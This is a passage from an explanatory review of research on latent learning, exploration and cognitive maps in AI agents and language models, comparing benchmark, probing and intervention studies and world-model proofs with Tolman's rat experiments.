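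To test whether agents can make detours without practice, an experimenter would have to exclude all detour problems from training. Testing the agents in a new maze is not enough if they have practised detours in other mazes. Lampinen and colleagues' gridworld would suit this test because the doors in each maze stay in the same place throughout training. The experimenter could close one door in a familiar maze and retrieve old episodes in which the agent had used the other doors.

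## Language models

Lampinen and colleagues, and Fang and Rajan, tested networks that had learned only from small artificial tasks. Large language models first learn to predict the next token in an enormous amount of human writing, and are then usually trained further with rewards. Researchers have looked for latent learning in these models by studying what a model gains from a period of training without reward, and how a model that has finished training performs in a place it has just explored.

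### Training on unmarked answers

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* that language models learn without reward, as Tolman's rats did. The team trained six small open models from the Llama and Qwen families on mathematics problems.

In ordinary rewarded training, the model writes four answers to each problem, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1. The training method then calculates an *advantage* for each answer, which is how much better it did than the rest of its group:

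advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the next update makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

In the unrewarded phase, the model also wrote four answers to each problem, but Xiong and colleagues did not grade them and set every advantage to 1. Each update therefore pushed the model towards all four answers, including the wrong ones. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from a reference copy, which in this kind of training is usually the model as it was at the start.

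Some models had only the unrewarded phase, some had only rewarded training, and some had the unrewarded phase followed by rewarded training. The table shows their average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
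| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models scored higher with two-stage training, but only by 0.4 to 3.1 points. Two of the benchmarks are very small, with 30 problems in AIME24 and 40 in AMC23, yet each counts for a sixth of the average. One more correct answer on AIME24 raises the average by 0.56 points, more than Llama 3B's whole gain. Qwen 1.5B gained the most, but 2.5 of its 3.1 points come from five extra correct answers on these two benchmarks. Xiong and colleagues also report the best average each model reached, without margins of error, so luck probably contributed to every figure in the table.

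The gain was larger when models had to operate a phone from pictures of its screen. On GUI-Odyssey, a set of tasks that involve several apps, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights got 34.8% of steps right after training with rewards only and 41.4% after two-stage training. Results on other screen tasks were mixed. On one, the 7B model's score fell from 56.9% before training to 50.9% with rewards only and 51.0% with both stages.

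### Was the learning latent?

Xiong and colleagues compare the modest improvement without reward, and the further improvement once rewards began, to Blodgett's and Tolman's experiments with rats. A little improvement before reward is consistent with the comparison, since Tolman and Honzik's unrewarded rats also improved slightly. But Llama 8B's learning was not latent, because it showed clearly in the model's scores before any reward. Its average more than doubled, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.0% to 64.4%.

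In the latent learning experiments, rats that were first fed in the maze late in the experiment needed only one meal there to catch up with rats that had eaten there every day. To look for the same effect in a language model, an experimenter would need its scores after the first few rewarded updates, because the best score from a whole training run doesn't show how quickly the model improved.

It is also unclear what the models were exploring. Unlike a rat, which learns where an alley goes by wandering down it, a model that writes an unmarked answer gets no information about whether the answer is right. Apart from the problems, it trains only on text it produced. This can change which of its possible answers it tends to give, but it doesn't teach the model a layout.

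### How unmarked answers can raise a score

Suppose a model gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%. If every advantage is 1, training pushes the model towards A four times as often as towards B. But each push towards B is four times as strong, because pushes towards an answer get weaker as that answer becomes more likely, so on average they cancel out.

Two details of the training formula upset this balance. The first is a cap on how much more likely training can make a token, which applies when the method makes several updates from the same answers. If the cap is a 20% increase, the method stops raising the probability of a token that began at 5% once it reaches 6%, but a token that began at 90% can never reach its cap of 108%. The cap therefore limits rare choices more than common ones, which strengthens the answers the model already favours.

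The formula also divides each answer's weight by its length. On average, this has the same effect as giving each answer a reward of 1 divided by its length. The unrewarded phase therefore seems to include a small reward for short answers, much as removal from the maze may have been a small reward for Blodgett's unfed rats.

Either detail could raise a score without teaching the model any mathematics. A model's most probable answer is often its best one, and a model that writes at length may reach the 3,072-token limit before it gives an answer. Llama 8B's jump on GSM8K looks more like a change of this kind than a sudden improvement in arithmetic.

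Xiong and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why performance improves without reward. It assumes that the more useful a token is, the higher its probability under the current model relative to the reference copy. If so, training that strengthens this tendency will obviously help. But if the model has shifted towards a wrong method, the assumption is false and the same training could make performance worse.

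The theorem guarantees only that performance will not fall below the reference copy's. The current model and the reference copy are normally identical at the start of training, and in that case the theorem's formula for the updated model returns the same model. The proof also omits the division by length, which is one of the things that could change the model.

### Twice the training

Xiong and colleagues list 500 steps each for the unrewarded phase and rewarded training in mathematics, and 90 each in screen control. They report no purely rewarded run of 1,000 steps in mathematics or 180 in screen control. If both phases ran to their full length, the two-stage models had twice as many updates as the models they narrowly beat, so at least one of the five budgets was unequal.

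Tolman and Honzik's comparison was stricter than the one between the models, because their late-fed rats made as many runs as the always-fed rats but ate on fewer of them. The two-stage models apparently got all the rewarded training that the other models got, plus an extra phase.

A run with 1,000 rewarded steps would show whether the order of training matters or only the amount. Another useful control would use the first 500 steps to reward any short answer in the right format, correct or not. If this worked as well as the unrewarded phase, there would be no reason to call that phase exploration.

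### Early detour tests

Tests closer to Tolman's describe a layout to a trained model and then change the goal or the route. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) built an early set, described in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. Their prompts described rooms and the doors between them, with money in some of the rooms. The prompts could then change where the most money was, close a route or add a new one, and the model had to say where to go.

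The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4. The models could handle some simple layouts, but in more tangled ones they often used doors that did not exist, took needlessly long routes or travelled in loops. The researchers concluded that the models did not understand the structure of the layouts well enough to plan with it. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The shortcut prompts were easier than the sunburst maze in one way, since the model could read about the new connection instead of having to infer that it might exist.

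CogEval gave the whole layout in the prompt. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a layout that a network had to learn during training. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a start and a destination, a trained network almost always produced valid directions that reached the destination.

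The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a different legal one and making it continue from there. Replacing only about 1% of turns reduced the success rate of a network trained on shortest routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. With more frequent detours, the network failed almost completely. A map the researchers reconstructed from its directions included streets that did not exist and could not have been built.

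Networks trained on random journeys handled detours much better than those trained on shortest routes. Shortest routes rarely lead away from the destination, so they provide few examples of how to get back on course. Tolman had suggested that too much repetition of one path leads to a strip map, and the networks trained on shortest routes seem to have learned a very large collection of such maps.

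### Exploring before the goal is known

By 2025, models could act in a simulated world and gather their own information. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a procedure close to Tolman's design. The model first explores without reward for any length of time, and can reset the environment. It then faces a task in the same environment or a changed version of it. The model is told the type of task in advance, but not the particular goal or change.

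Their set of tests, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks in each:

- In the planning task, the model sees a target arrangement for part of the grid and has to bring it about.
- In the prediction task, it watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the correct final picture from six.
- In the change task, one of the rules changes partway through, and the model has to report when.

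The worlds include simple games and simulations of processes such as plant growth, so the map is mostly of states rather than places. The planning task is the closest to a late-reward test because the goal appears only after exploration and the model gets no rewarded practice. The model can still learn a little from its own moves during the attempt.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the five models that Warrier and colleagues tested first, averaging 27.5%, compared with 90.2% for humans. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 25.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 scored between 15% and 20%. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 39.9%, with 55.8% on planning, 44.2% on prediction and 19.8% on detecting changes.

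Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. They based the human score of 90.2% on the 80th percentile for each problem, to represent a person who was making an effort. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives full marks even if only five of the 20 people succeed. The models had one attempt at each problem, but they had no time limit on each step, whereas people had to keep up with a moving display. The gap is probably real, but a typical participant would have been closer to the models than 90.2% suggests.

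*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary layout of three connected rooms with four objects in each. The model was given the names of the objects and up to 20 steps to look around, with no task except to learn the layout. It could turn, look, or go to an object it could see. It then answered questions such as which direction one object was from another, or what it would see from a given spot. It received short text descriptions in one version and pictures in another.

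The researchers also gave models the records of a scripted program that explored the rooms systematically, so that the models only had to reason about what it had seen. The table shows average scores for the three strongest models and for people, in per cent:

| | Text, own exploration | Text, scripted | Pictures, own exploration | Pictures, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
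| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| People | 86.7 | Not tested | 96.4 | Not tested |

Only three people took part, and each saw five layouts in each version, so the human figures are rough. They suggest that the best model was close to human performance with text but far from it with pictures. With text, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did better than the people at giving the coordinates of every object. A model that can answer these questions from text has worked out relations between places that no single observation contained. Its failures with pictures may come from misreading the pictures rather than from an inability to build a map.

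In both studies, the models were told that they were exploring for a purpose. Nobody could tell Blodgett's rats about the test to come, so their learning was more plausibly a by-product of wandering.

### What the models missed while exploring

Some of the low scores reflect poor exploration. In AutumnBench, people spent about a quarter of their actions on resets and waiting, split about evenly between the two. The first five models each spent less than 7%, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, perhaps with one thing changed, as in an experiment, but the models did this much less.

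One of Claude 4 Sonnet's records shows why waiting matters. In this world, a blue cell seems to drift by itself. Claude pressed the arrow keys, saw the cell move and concluded that the keys moved it, mostly in the opposite direction. In the test, Claude noticed that the cell moved while nobody pressed anything, and then looked for a pattern in the movements.

Warrier and colleagues also measured what share of a world's rules came into play during exploration. The average was 92.5% for people and between 69% and 83% for the models. Models generally did better in worlds where they had triggered more of the rules. This may partly be because both exploration and the tests are easier in simple worlds.

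Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world, and it still did worse than people on all three types of task, so seeing everything would not have been enough to match people. Like Martinet and colleagues' simulated rats in the large maze, the program had a correct model but could not always use it.

*Theory of Space* isolates the effect of exploration more easily, because the same model can reason from its own exploration record or from another explorer's. With text, GPT-5.2 took 11.4 steps on average and scored 72.0%. It scored 83.9% when it read the record of a simple program that took about nine steps. The shorter record was therefore more useful, which step counts alone would not show. GPT-5.2 tended to go through each new door before it had fully explored the room it was in. Gemini 3 Pro usually looked all round a room first, and its score dropped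 less when it explored for itself.

### When the world changes

The change task was the hardest part of AutumnBench for Claude Opus 4.6 and for most of the other models. They often kept the rules they had learned while exploring, even after noting that new observations contradicted them.

Zhang and colleagues moved or turned four objects after the model had explored. The model kept its earlier record and had to look round again to find the changes. With text, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro found nearly all of them. With pictures, GPT-5.2 scored 68.0% for finding objects that had moved but only 14.3% for objects that had turned, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.5% and 23.9%.

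The researchers also asked for a written map after the second look. In the picture version, GPT-5.2's map still had a turned object facing its old direction 68.9% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro's did 51.1% of the time. Both models often misperceived which way an object faced, which explains some of these errors. But the errors for moved objects also tended to point back towards the old position, which misperception alone would not produce.

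Neither study closes a route that the model knew, so both test whether the model notices a change, not whether it can find a detour. The older CogEval prompts and the taxi study are closer to the insight maze in this respect.

### Routes through fifteen cities

In *Thinking on Maps*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing routes. They turned small areas of 15 cities, including Beijing, Paris and New York, into grids of 20 by 20 cells with roads, junctions and about 15 landmarks. The agent saw only the five-by-five block around it. A fixed rule determined which landmark it should visit next, and a program took it there by the shortest road, so the model had few decisions to make while exploring. Changing the rule made almost no difference.

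What did matter was how the agent kept its record. In the simplest condition, it had only the running conversation. In another, it had an orderly list of the places it had passed, what was visible from each, and the routes between landmarks. In a third, it had a graph, which recorded only which places the roads connected. The table shows how often each model could pick the shortest of four routes, in per cent, where guessing would give 25:

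| Model | Conversation | List of places and routes | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.7 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Claude 4.5 | 58.3 | 95.0 | 91.7 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.3 | 58.3 | 88.3 |

The agent might have found some answers by looking up a route it had already travelled. But with 15 landmarks and about one visit to each, the list of journeys would cover only about 14 of the 105 pairs of landmarks, so in most cases the agent probably had to combine parts of different journeys. However, it only had to compare four routes given in the question, which is easier than finding one.

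The graph is in effect a written transition model. It helped with routes, but GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about direction fell from 53.3% with the conversation to 31.7% with the graph, and DeepSeek's fell from 51.7% to 25.0%, which is chance level. The graph left out directions and distances, so it could support a detour but not a shortcut across open ground.

Extra computation when answering also affected scores. When prompted to make a plan, produce several answers and choose among them, DeepSeek raised its overall score with the same list of places from 55.8% to 73.9%. The list already contained the necessary information, so the lower score was a failure to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored well, did slightly worse with the longer procedure.

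Wei and colleagues compare models with each other and not with people, and none of their tasks blocks a road. Such a task would be easy to add. After the agent had explored, the researchers could tell it that a particular road was closed and ask it for a route, with the old best route among the options. A model that had only learned which route was usual would pick the old one, even though it was now blocked.

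Newer models have since replaced all the models tested in these three studies. The rise from 27.5% to 39.9% on AutumnBench suggests that the scores go out of date quickly, so they are better evidence of what kinds of mistake to look for than of what current models can do.

### Mazes the model may have read about

Unlike a rat, a language model may have read thousands of descriptions of mazes, including Tolman's experiments and the puzzles researchers use as tests. This creates two problems for an experimenter.

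First, the model may already know the particular layout. Momennejad and colleagues took their layouts from experiments with people but wrote new prompts, so the models could not have read the prompts before. Once a test is public, though, later models may train on it, so Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private. Zhang and colleagues generate their rooms at random, so a memorised layout would not help. Wei and colleagues take their city areas from OpenStreetMap, a public map that the models may well have seen, although a few streets would be hard to recognise after conversion to a coarse grid.

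The second problem remains even if the layout is new. The model may have trained on so many similar problems that it can guess the answer or follow a familiar procedure, as an agent can after training in thousands of other mazes. This training can also mislead it. Arrow keys usually control something, which may be why Claude 4 Sonnet inferred that they controlled the blue cell.

In the matched control, the same model answers the same questions without exploring, or after being given the record of a different layout. If it does nearly as well, it did not need a map of the layout being tested. Making up odd names for rooms and objects is an easier precaution, but it only prevents recognition and does not show how much the exploration contributed.

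### A map in the context or in the weights

In AutumnBench, *Theory of Space* and *Thinking on Maps*, what the model learns by exploring is kept in its context, usually as a record of what it did and saw, and its weights don't change. AutumnBench included the full record in every request, and by the end of a test the record averaged between about 13,000 and 65,000 tokens, depending on the model. This is like letting a person keep a complete notebook of the journey and reread it before each decision.

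Such a record can serve as a cognitive map, but using it well shows only that a model can work out a layout from notes. The model may not be able to do the same with a place it learned about in training, just as Lampinen and colleagues' networks could reverse a fact in their context but not one stored only in their weights. Vafa and colleagues' taxi networks had the whole city in their weights and only the current journey in their context, so the newer results don't show that the problem found in those networks has gone away.

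An experimenter could test for latent learning in a model's weights by training the model on records of exploration that never mention the later goal, then asking it for a route to that goal without the records in its context. Giving a second copy of the model the same records in its context would show how much of any failure came from storing the information in the weights.

Zhang and colleagues had models write out a map giving the position and direction of every object they had seen. With text, these maps were about 80% correct. When given the true map, the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly, so most of their mistakes came from building the map rather than using it. Yet telling a model to write its own map before answering made its answers slightly worse. The written map evidently left out something the model could otherwise get from its record.

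Writing a map before acting can help in longer tasks. In *MAP*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had agents explore a simulated household described in text, write a summary of its rooms and objects, and only then carry out a task such as finding an object and moving it. With this method, a small Qwen model scored 61.1%, up from 31.8% when it planned step by step with the same total number of steps. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 96.6% to 99.6% in the same comparison. The small model scored only 39.0% when it made its map while carrying out the task.

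The comparison gave all agents the same number of steps, but those that mapped first also had general rules gathered from other households. They knew their task while mapping, so this was not latent learning. The result does suggest that the timing of information gathering can matter as much as the amount.

Liu and colleagues then tried to build some of this ability into a model's weights through training. They trained one copy of a small model on about 2,000 runs in which larger models mapped first and then acted, and another on 2,000 expert runs that went straight to the task. In new household tasks without a written map, the first copy succeeded 87.1% of the time and the second 78.2%. Part of the difference may be due to the length of the first copy's training runs, which were probably longer because they included exploration. If the test households were new, the first copy's weights could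 not have contained maps of them, so it had more likely learned how to explore and how such households tend to work. When it also wrote a map of the household it was in, its success rate rose to 94.1%.

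## Evidence from inside the system and from mathematical proof

Researchers can't always design a behavioural test that separates a map from a habit that happens to give the right answer. But with an artificial agent, they can record all its internal activity, try to read a map out of it, and change that activity to see where the agent then goes. Researchers have also proved mathematically that agents with a wide enough range of abilities must have stored a model of their environment.

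### Reading and changing internal activity

Decoding means training a small program, called a probe, to recover some fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose an agent's memory is a list of 32 numbers. The researchers record the list at thousands of moments, note what was in front of the agent each time, and train the probe on these pairs while the agent's own weights stay fixed. They then test the probe in mazes it has not trained on. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives each possible answer a score:

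score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₃₂g₃₂

The g's are the agent's activity, and the w's are the weights the probe has learned for that answer. If "wall" scores higher than "open floor", the probe outputs "wall".

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network's activity, but the agent may not use it. The probe may also compute some of the information itself. To control for this, researchers can train the same probe on the agent's raw observations and on the activity of an untrained network. The result is evidence about what the agent has learned only if the probe does better on the trained network than on these controls.

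*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows the problem in a language model. In this 2026 study, researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B a fully visible grid to navigate and trained probes to label each cell from the model's activity. In larger grids, the probes found the exact positions of the agent and goal less often, but their average error was small. Because the model had just read the whole layout, we would expect its activity to contain some trace of it. It is harder to tell whether the model uses that information to choose its moves.

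Researchers can address this question by intervening on the agent's internal state and checking whether its route changes as the supposed map predicts. Brain lesions and Trappe's phase scrambling are also interventions, but they only do damage, which can worsen a learner's performance for many reasons. Making an agent take a particular new route is more convincing.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

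In an influential early study of this kind, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and a running record of their own position and heading, with no sight or touch. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

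The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never entered. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest path and a failed run counts as zero. Because the agents always knew the direction of the goal, Wijmans and colleagues compared them with a simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. The program's efficiency was only 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall. The agents must therefore have learned more than this strategy, though some of what they learned may have been general knowledge of how houses are laid out.

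The agents also relied on long memories. They almost never succeeded when they could use only the latest step, and their performance improved with longer memory up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of walking.

The researchers adapted the shortcut test from Emil Menzel's work with chimpanzees. Menzel had a chimpanzee carried around an enclosure and shown where food was hidden. Once released, it took shorter routes than the one it had been carried along. In the artificial version, one agent found its way from a start to a goal. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second agent, which had learned in other houses to use such memories, and put the second agent at the start.

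The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. But second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one that an untrained network produced on the same walk, scored only 13 points lower. The memory therefore accounted for about 13 of the 22 points, and something else accounted for the rest. The transplanted memory helped just as much when the second agent had to go from the goal back to the start.

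Most of the shortcuts skipped loops and dead ends in the first agent's route. Probes trained to recover where an agent had been did worst on these excursions, which suggests that the agents tended to forget them. Such a shortcut could come from a strip map with the excursions missing. Some shortcuts also crossed parts of the house that the first agent had never visited, which is better evidence of a broader map.

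Wijmans and colleagues also trained a network to draw a floor plan from an agent's memory, covering places within 2.5 metres of its path. The area shared by the drawn and true plans, divided by the total area the two covered, averaged 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. When an agent had walked along one wall of a corridor, the drawing often included the opposite wall. The drawing network was trained on many houses, so some of that wall probably came from its training rather than the agent's memory.

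The same method gave no convincing evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, even though sighted agents take more efficient routes than blind ones. The researchers suspect that sighted agents can find easier solutions that don't require a map. Sighted agents may instead have maps in a form the method can't read, so a failed probe is weak evidence that an agent has no map.

### A robot with cameras

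In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a sighted agent on a real robot over 262 runs. The agent was a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning in a simulator that imitated how the robot speeds up, slows down and responds to commands. With this training, the agent succeeded in 92.5% of its runs in a real building, compared with 10% for an agent trained with instant changes of speed.

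The researchers first asked whether the agent had learned to predict its own movements. In simulation, they changed how quickly the robot responded to commands and how smoothly it settled at a new speed, and separately added errors to its record of its own movement. They scaled the changes by how far each would shift the robot's path over five seconds, to make them comparable. The added errors hurt performance most, but the changes to the robot hurt it almost as much. This fits an agent that predicts where each command will take it and corrects the prediction from its sensors. However, a habit finely tuned to one robot would also fail on a robot that responds differently.

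They then trained a linear probe to predict the robot's future position from its memory. Over 20 steps, about six seconds, the average error was 0.77 metres. The robot's top speed in training was one metre a second, so it could have travelled up to about six metres. The probe often predicted turns but became unreliable further ahead. The error fell to 0.44 metres when the probe also received the goal and the last action before the predicted moment. That action had not yet happened when the memory was recorded, so the lower error partly reflects this extra information. As with the agents in ForageWorld, a baseline that used the robot's current movement would make these errors easier to interpret.

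Another probe recovered the layout of the three-by-three-metre area around the robot, including doors and glass walls. The robot's depth sensors probably covered much of this area at the time, so this result doesn't show that it remembered rooms it had left.

Janny and colleagues also erased the memory during runs in the real building:

| When the memory was erased | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 40% |
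| Within two metres of the goal | 100% |
| Near the goal and every 30 seconds | 85% |
| Near the goal and every 10 seconds | 80% |
| Near the goal and every 3 seconds | 75% |

Each condition had at most 20 runs, so the last three figures could easily differ by chance. The drop from 100% to 75% suggests that memory helped, and the researchers saw the robot get stuck after forgetting where it had already searched. But the robot still usually arrived with only three seconds of memory, which is too little to keep a lasting map of the building.

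In the first row, the robot surprisingly did worst with its memory intact. The goal's coordinates were measured from where the run began. After each erasure, the researchers restated them relative to the robot's current position, which seems to have helped it over the last metre. Each erasure therefore combined the harm of losing memory with the benefit of updated coordinates.

In one run, people blocking a door on the robot's route created an accidental detour test. The robot turned away, tried to find a way past some glass panels, turned back, and reached the goal through another door. Its estimate of future reward fell during the failed attempt and jumped when it turned back, before it reached the other door. This suggests that it predicted that the new direction would lead to the goal. But it had tried a useless route first, and this was a single run. The robot failed every attempt at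 another trip, where the real path was much longer than the straight line to the goal.

### Planting a plan in a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence from intervention. Its agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish. The agent is a recurrent network with no built-in transition model, and it updates its internal state three times before each move.

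Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this game might record, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or that the agent never will. The plan might also record which way the agent will next push a box off the square, if at all. Linear probes could predict both from the agent's activity and did much better than probes that used only the visible board. The probe for a square needed only the 32 numbers that the network keeps for that square.

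Together, the predictions for all 64 squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked path and formed another. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was still working on its plan.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the direction leading into it. To mark a square, they added the probe's weights for the chosen answer to the agent's activity at that square. Suppose the activity is (1, 2) and the weights for "never" are (0.5, −1). The score for "never" is then 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. Adding the weights changes the activity to (1.5, 1) and raises the score to 0.75 − 1 =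 −0.25. If the agent uses the same pattern to choose a route, it should be less likely to use that square.

The researchers tried this on 200 levels where the agent itself had two routes and 200 where a box did, changing one of the network's three layers at a time. They counted a success only if the agent finished the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar size. The table shows the success rates in per cent:

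| Layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for the random patterns varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the control figures are rough. The effect of the real patterns is still hard to explain unless the agent uses them to choose its route, because they made it take a worse route than it normally would and then complete the level. The researchers kept the "never" marks in place throughout but stopped adding the direction once the agent or box had followed it, so the agent had to find the rest of the long route itself.

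This is strong evidence of a plan but weaker evidence of latent learning, because the agent could see every wall and did not need to remember a layout from earlier exploration. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, which is close to a detour test with the whole maze in view.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later reported a limit to this kind of planning. A recurrent Sokoban network failed a 40-by-40 level because its plan faded and could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares.

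### A proof that capable agents contain a model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, in a certain setting, an agent that is good at reaching many different goals must have learned a world model of its environment. They define a world model as a transition model that gives a probability for each possible result of an action.

The proof makes these assumptions about the environment and the agent:

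- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, perhaps after many attempts.
- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent can observe the state fully and doesn't choose at random.
- Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher. A goal may also offer a choice between sequences.

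A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes the agent stays within this limit for every goal up to depth *n*, although the proof uses only a small set of them.

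If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent handles longer goals or fails less often. For P = 0.7, the error is at most 0.145 for a perfect agent with goals of depth 21. The same bound holds for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 if it can handle goals of depth 201.

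### Extracting the model from choices

The procedure needs only the agent's choices. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes, and an experimenter wants to find out whether the agent has learned this. The experimenter offers it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Turn left first, then push the door ten times and get through at most *k* times.
- Turn right first, then push the door ten times and get through more than *k* times.

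The agent's first turn shows which result it is betting on. The experimenter repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Best first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

A perfect agent switches to left at k = 7. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the agent switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8 with 10 pushes, so its estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

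To recover the whole model, the experimenter repeats this for every combination of state, action and result. If the walls are fixed and each action always has the same result in a given state, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so the recovered model is exact. In that case, one of the two options can be impossible, and any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to avoid it.

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. These agents had built-in transition models, though, so the experiment tests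 whether the procedure can recover a model, not whether model-free agents learn one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and can't always observe their state. For agents that choose partly at random, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two first turns achieves at least half the best possible success rate even though its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough for the proof.

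The goals in these proofs have no time limit, so after its first turn the agent can wander at random until it reaches the door again. It has to know how likely the door is to open, but not how to get there efficiently. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if slow routes carried a penalty.

### Why a few detours are not enough

The proof requires good performance on a large family of goals, whereas a detour test usually involves one choice. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. In the insight maze, a rat that takes path 3 has made one choice between two paths. It could have done so by luck, or by using a single stored association between the shared stretch and the block, without knowing anything about the rest of the room.

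Detour tests also break one of the theorem's assumptions, because they change the environment and the theorem covers only new goals in an unchanged one. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that does cover changes. It shows that an agent that can adapt to enough of them must have learned a causal model, which is a stronger requirement than a transition model. Suppose pressing a button always lights a lamp and opens a door at the same moment. A transition model can record this without recording whether the lamp's circuit opens the door, which matters only when someone removes the bulb. If a simple corridor is blocked, an agent with a transition model only has to delete one step, but neither proof shows that it will do this after encountering the wall once.

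Late-reward tests fit the theorem better because they change the goal but not the maze. However, "reach the food" is a goal of depth 1, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that depth. Even an agent that could reach any single place on request would not meet the theorem's conditions.

Richens and colleagues also show that a short-sighted agent, whose goals all concern the very next state, can be perfect without a model. If it presses the left button to open a door, an observer learns that the left button is at least as good as the right one, but not whether it works 5% or 95% of the time. The agent doesn't need to know this either. The result therefore allows for the kind of learner that stimulus-response theorists had in mind, as long as its goals don't involve several steps.

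### Where the kinds of evidence disagree

An experimenter may be able to recover a model from an agent that doesn't use one. Suppose a designer uses a map to work out the best move for every possible goal, stores the moves in a table and throws the map away. An experimenter could reconstruct the map from the table, even though an agent that follows the table never uses a map. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows the information is in the agent's policy but leaves open whether the agent plans with it.

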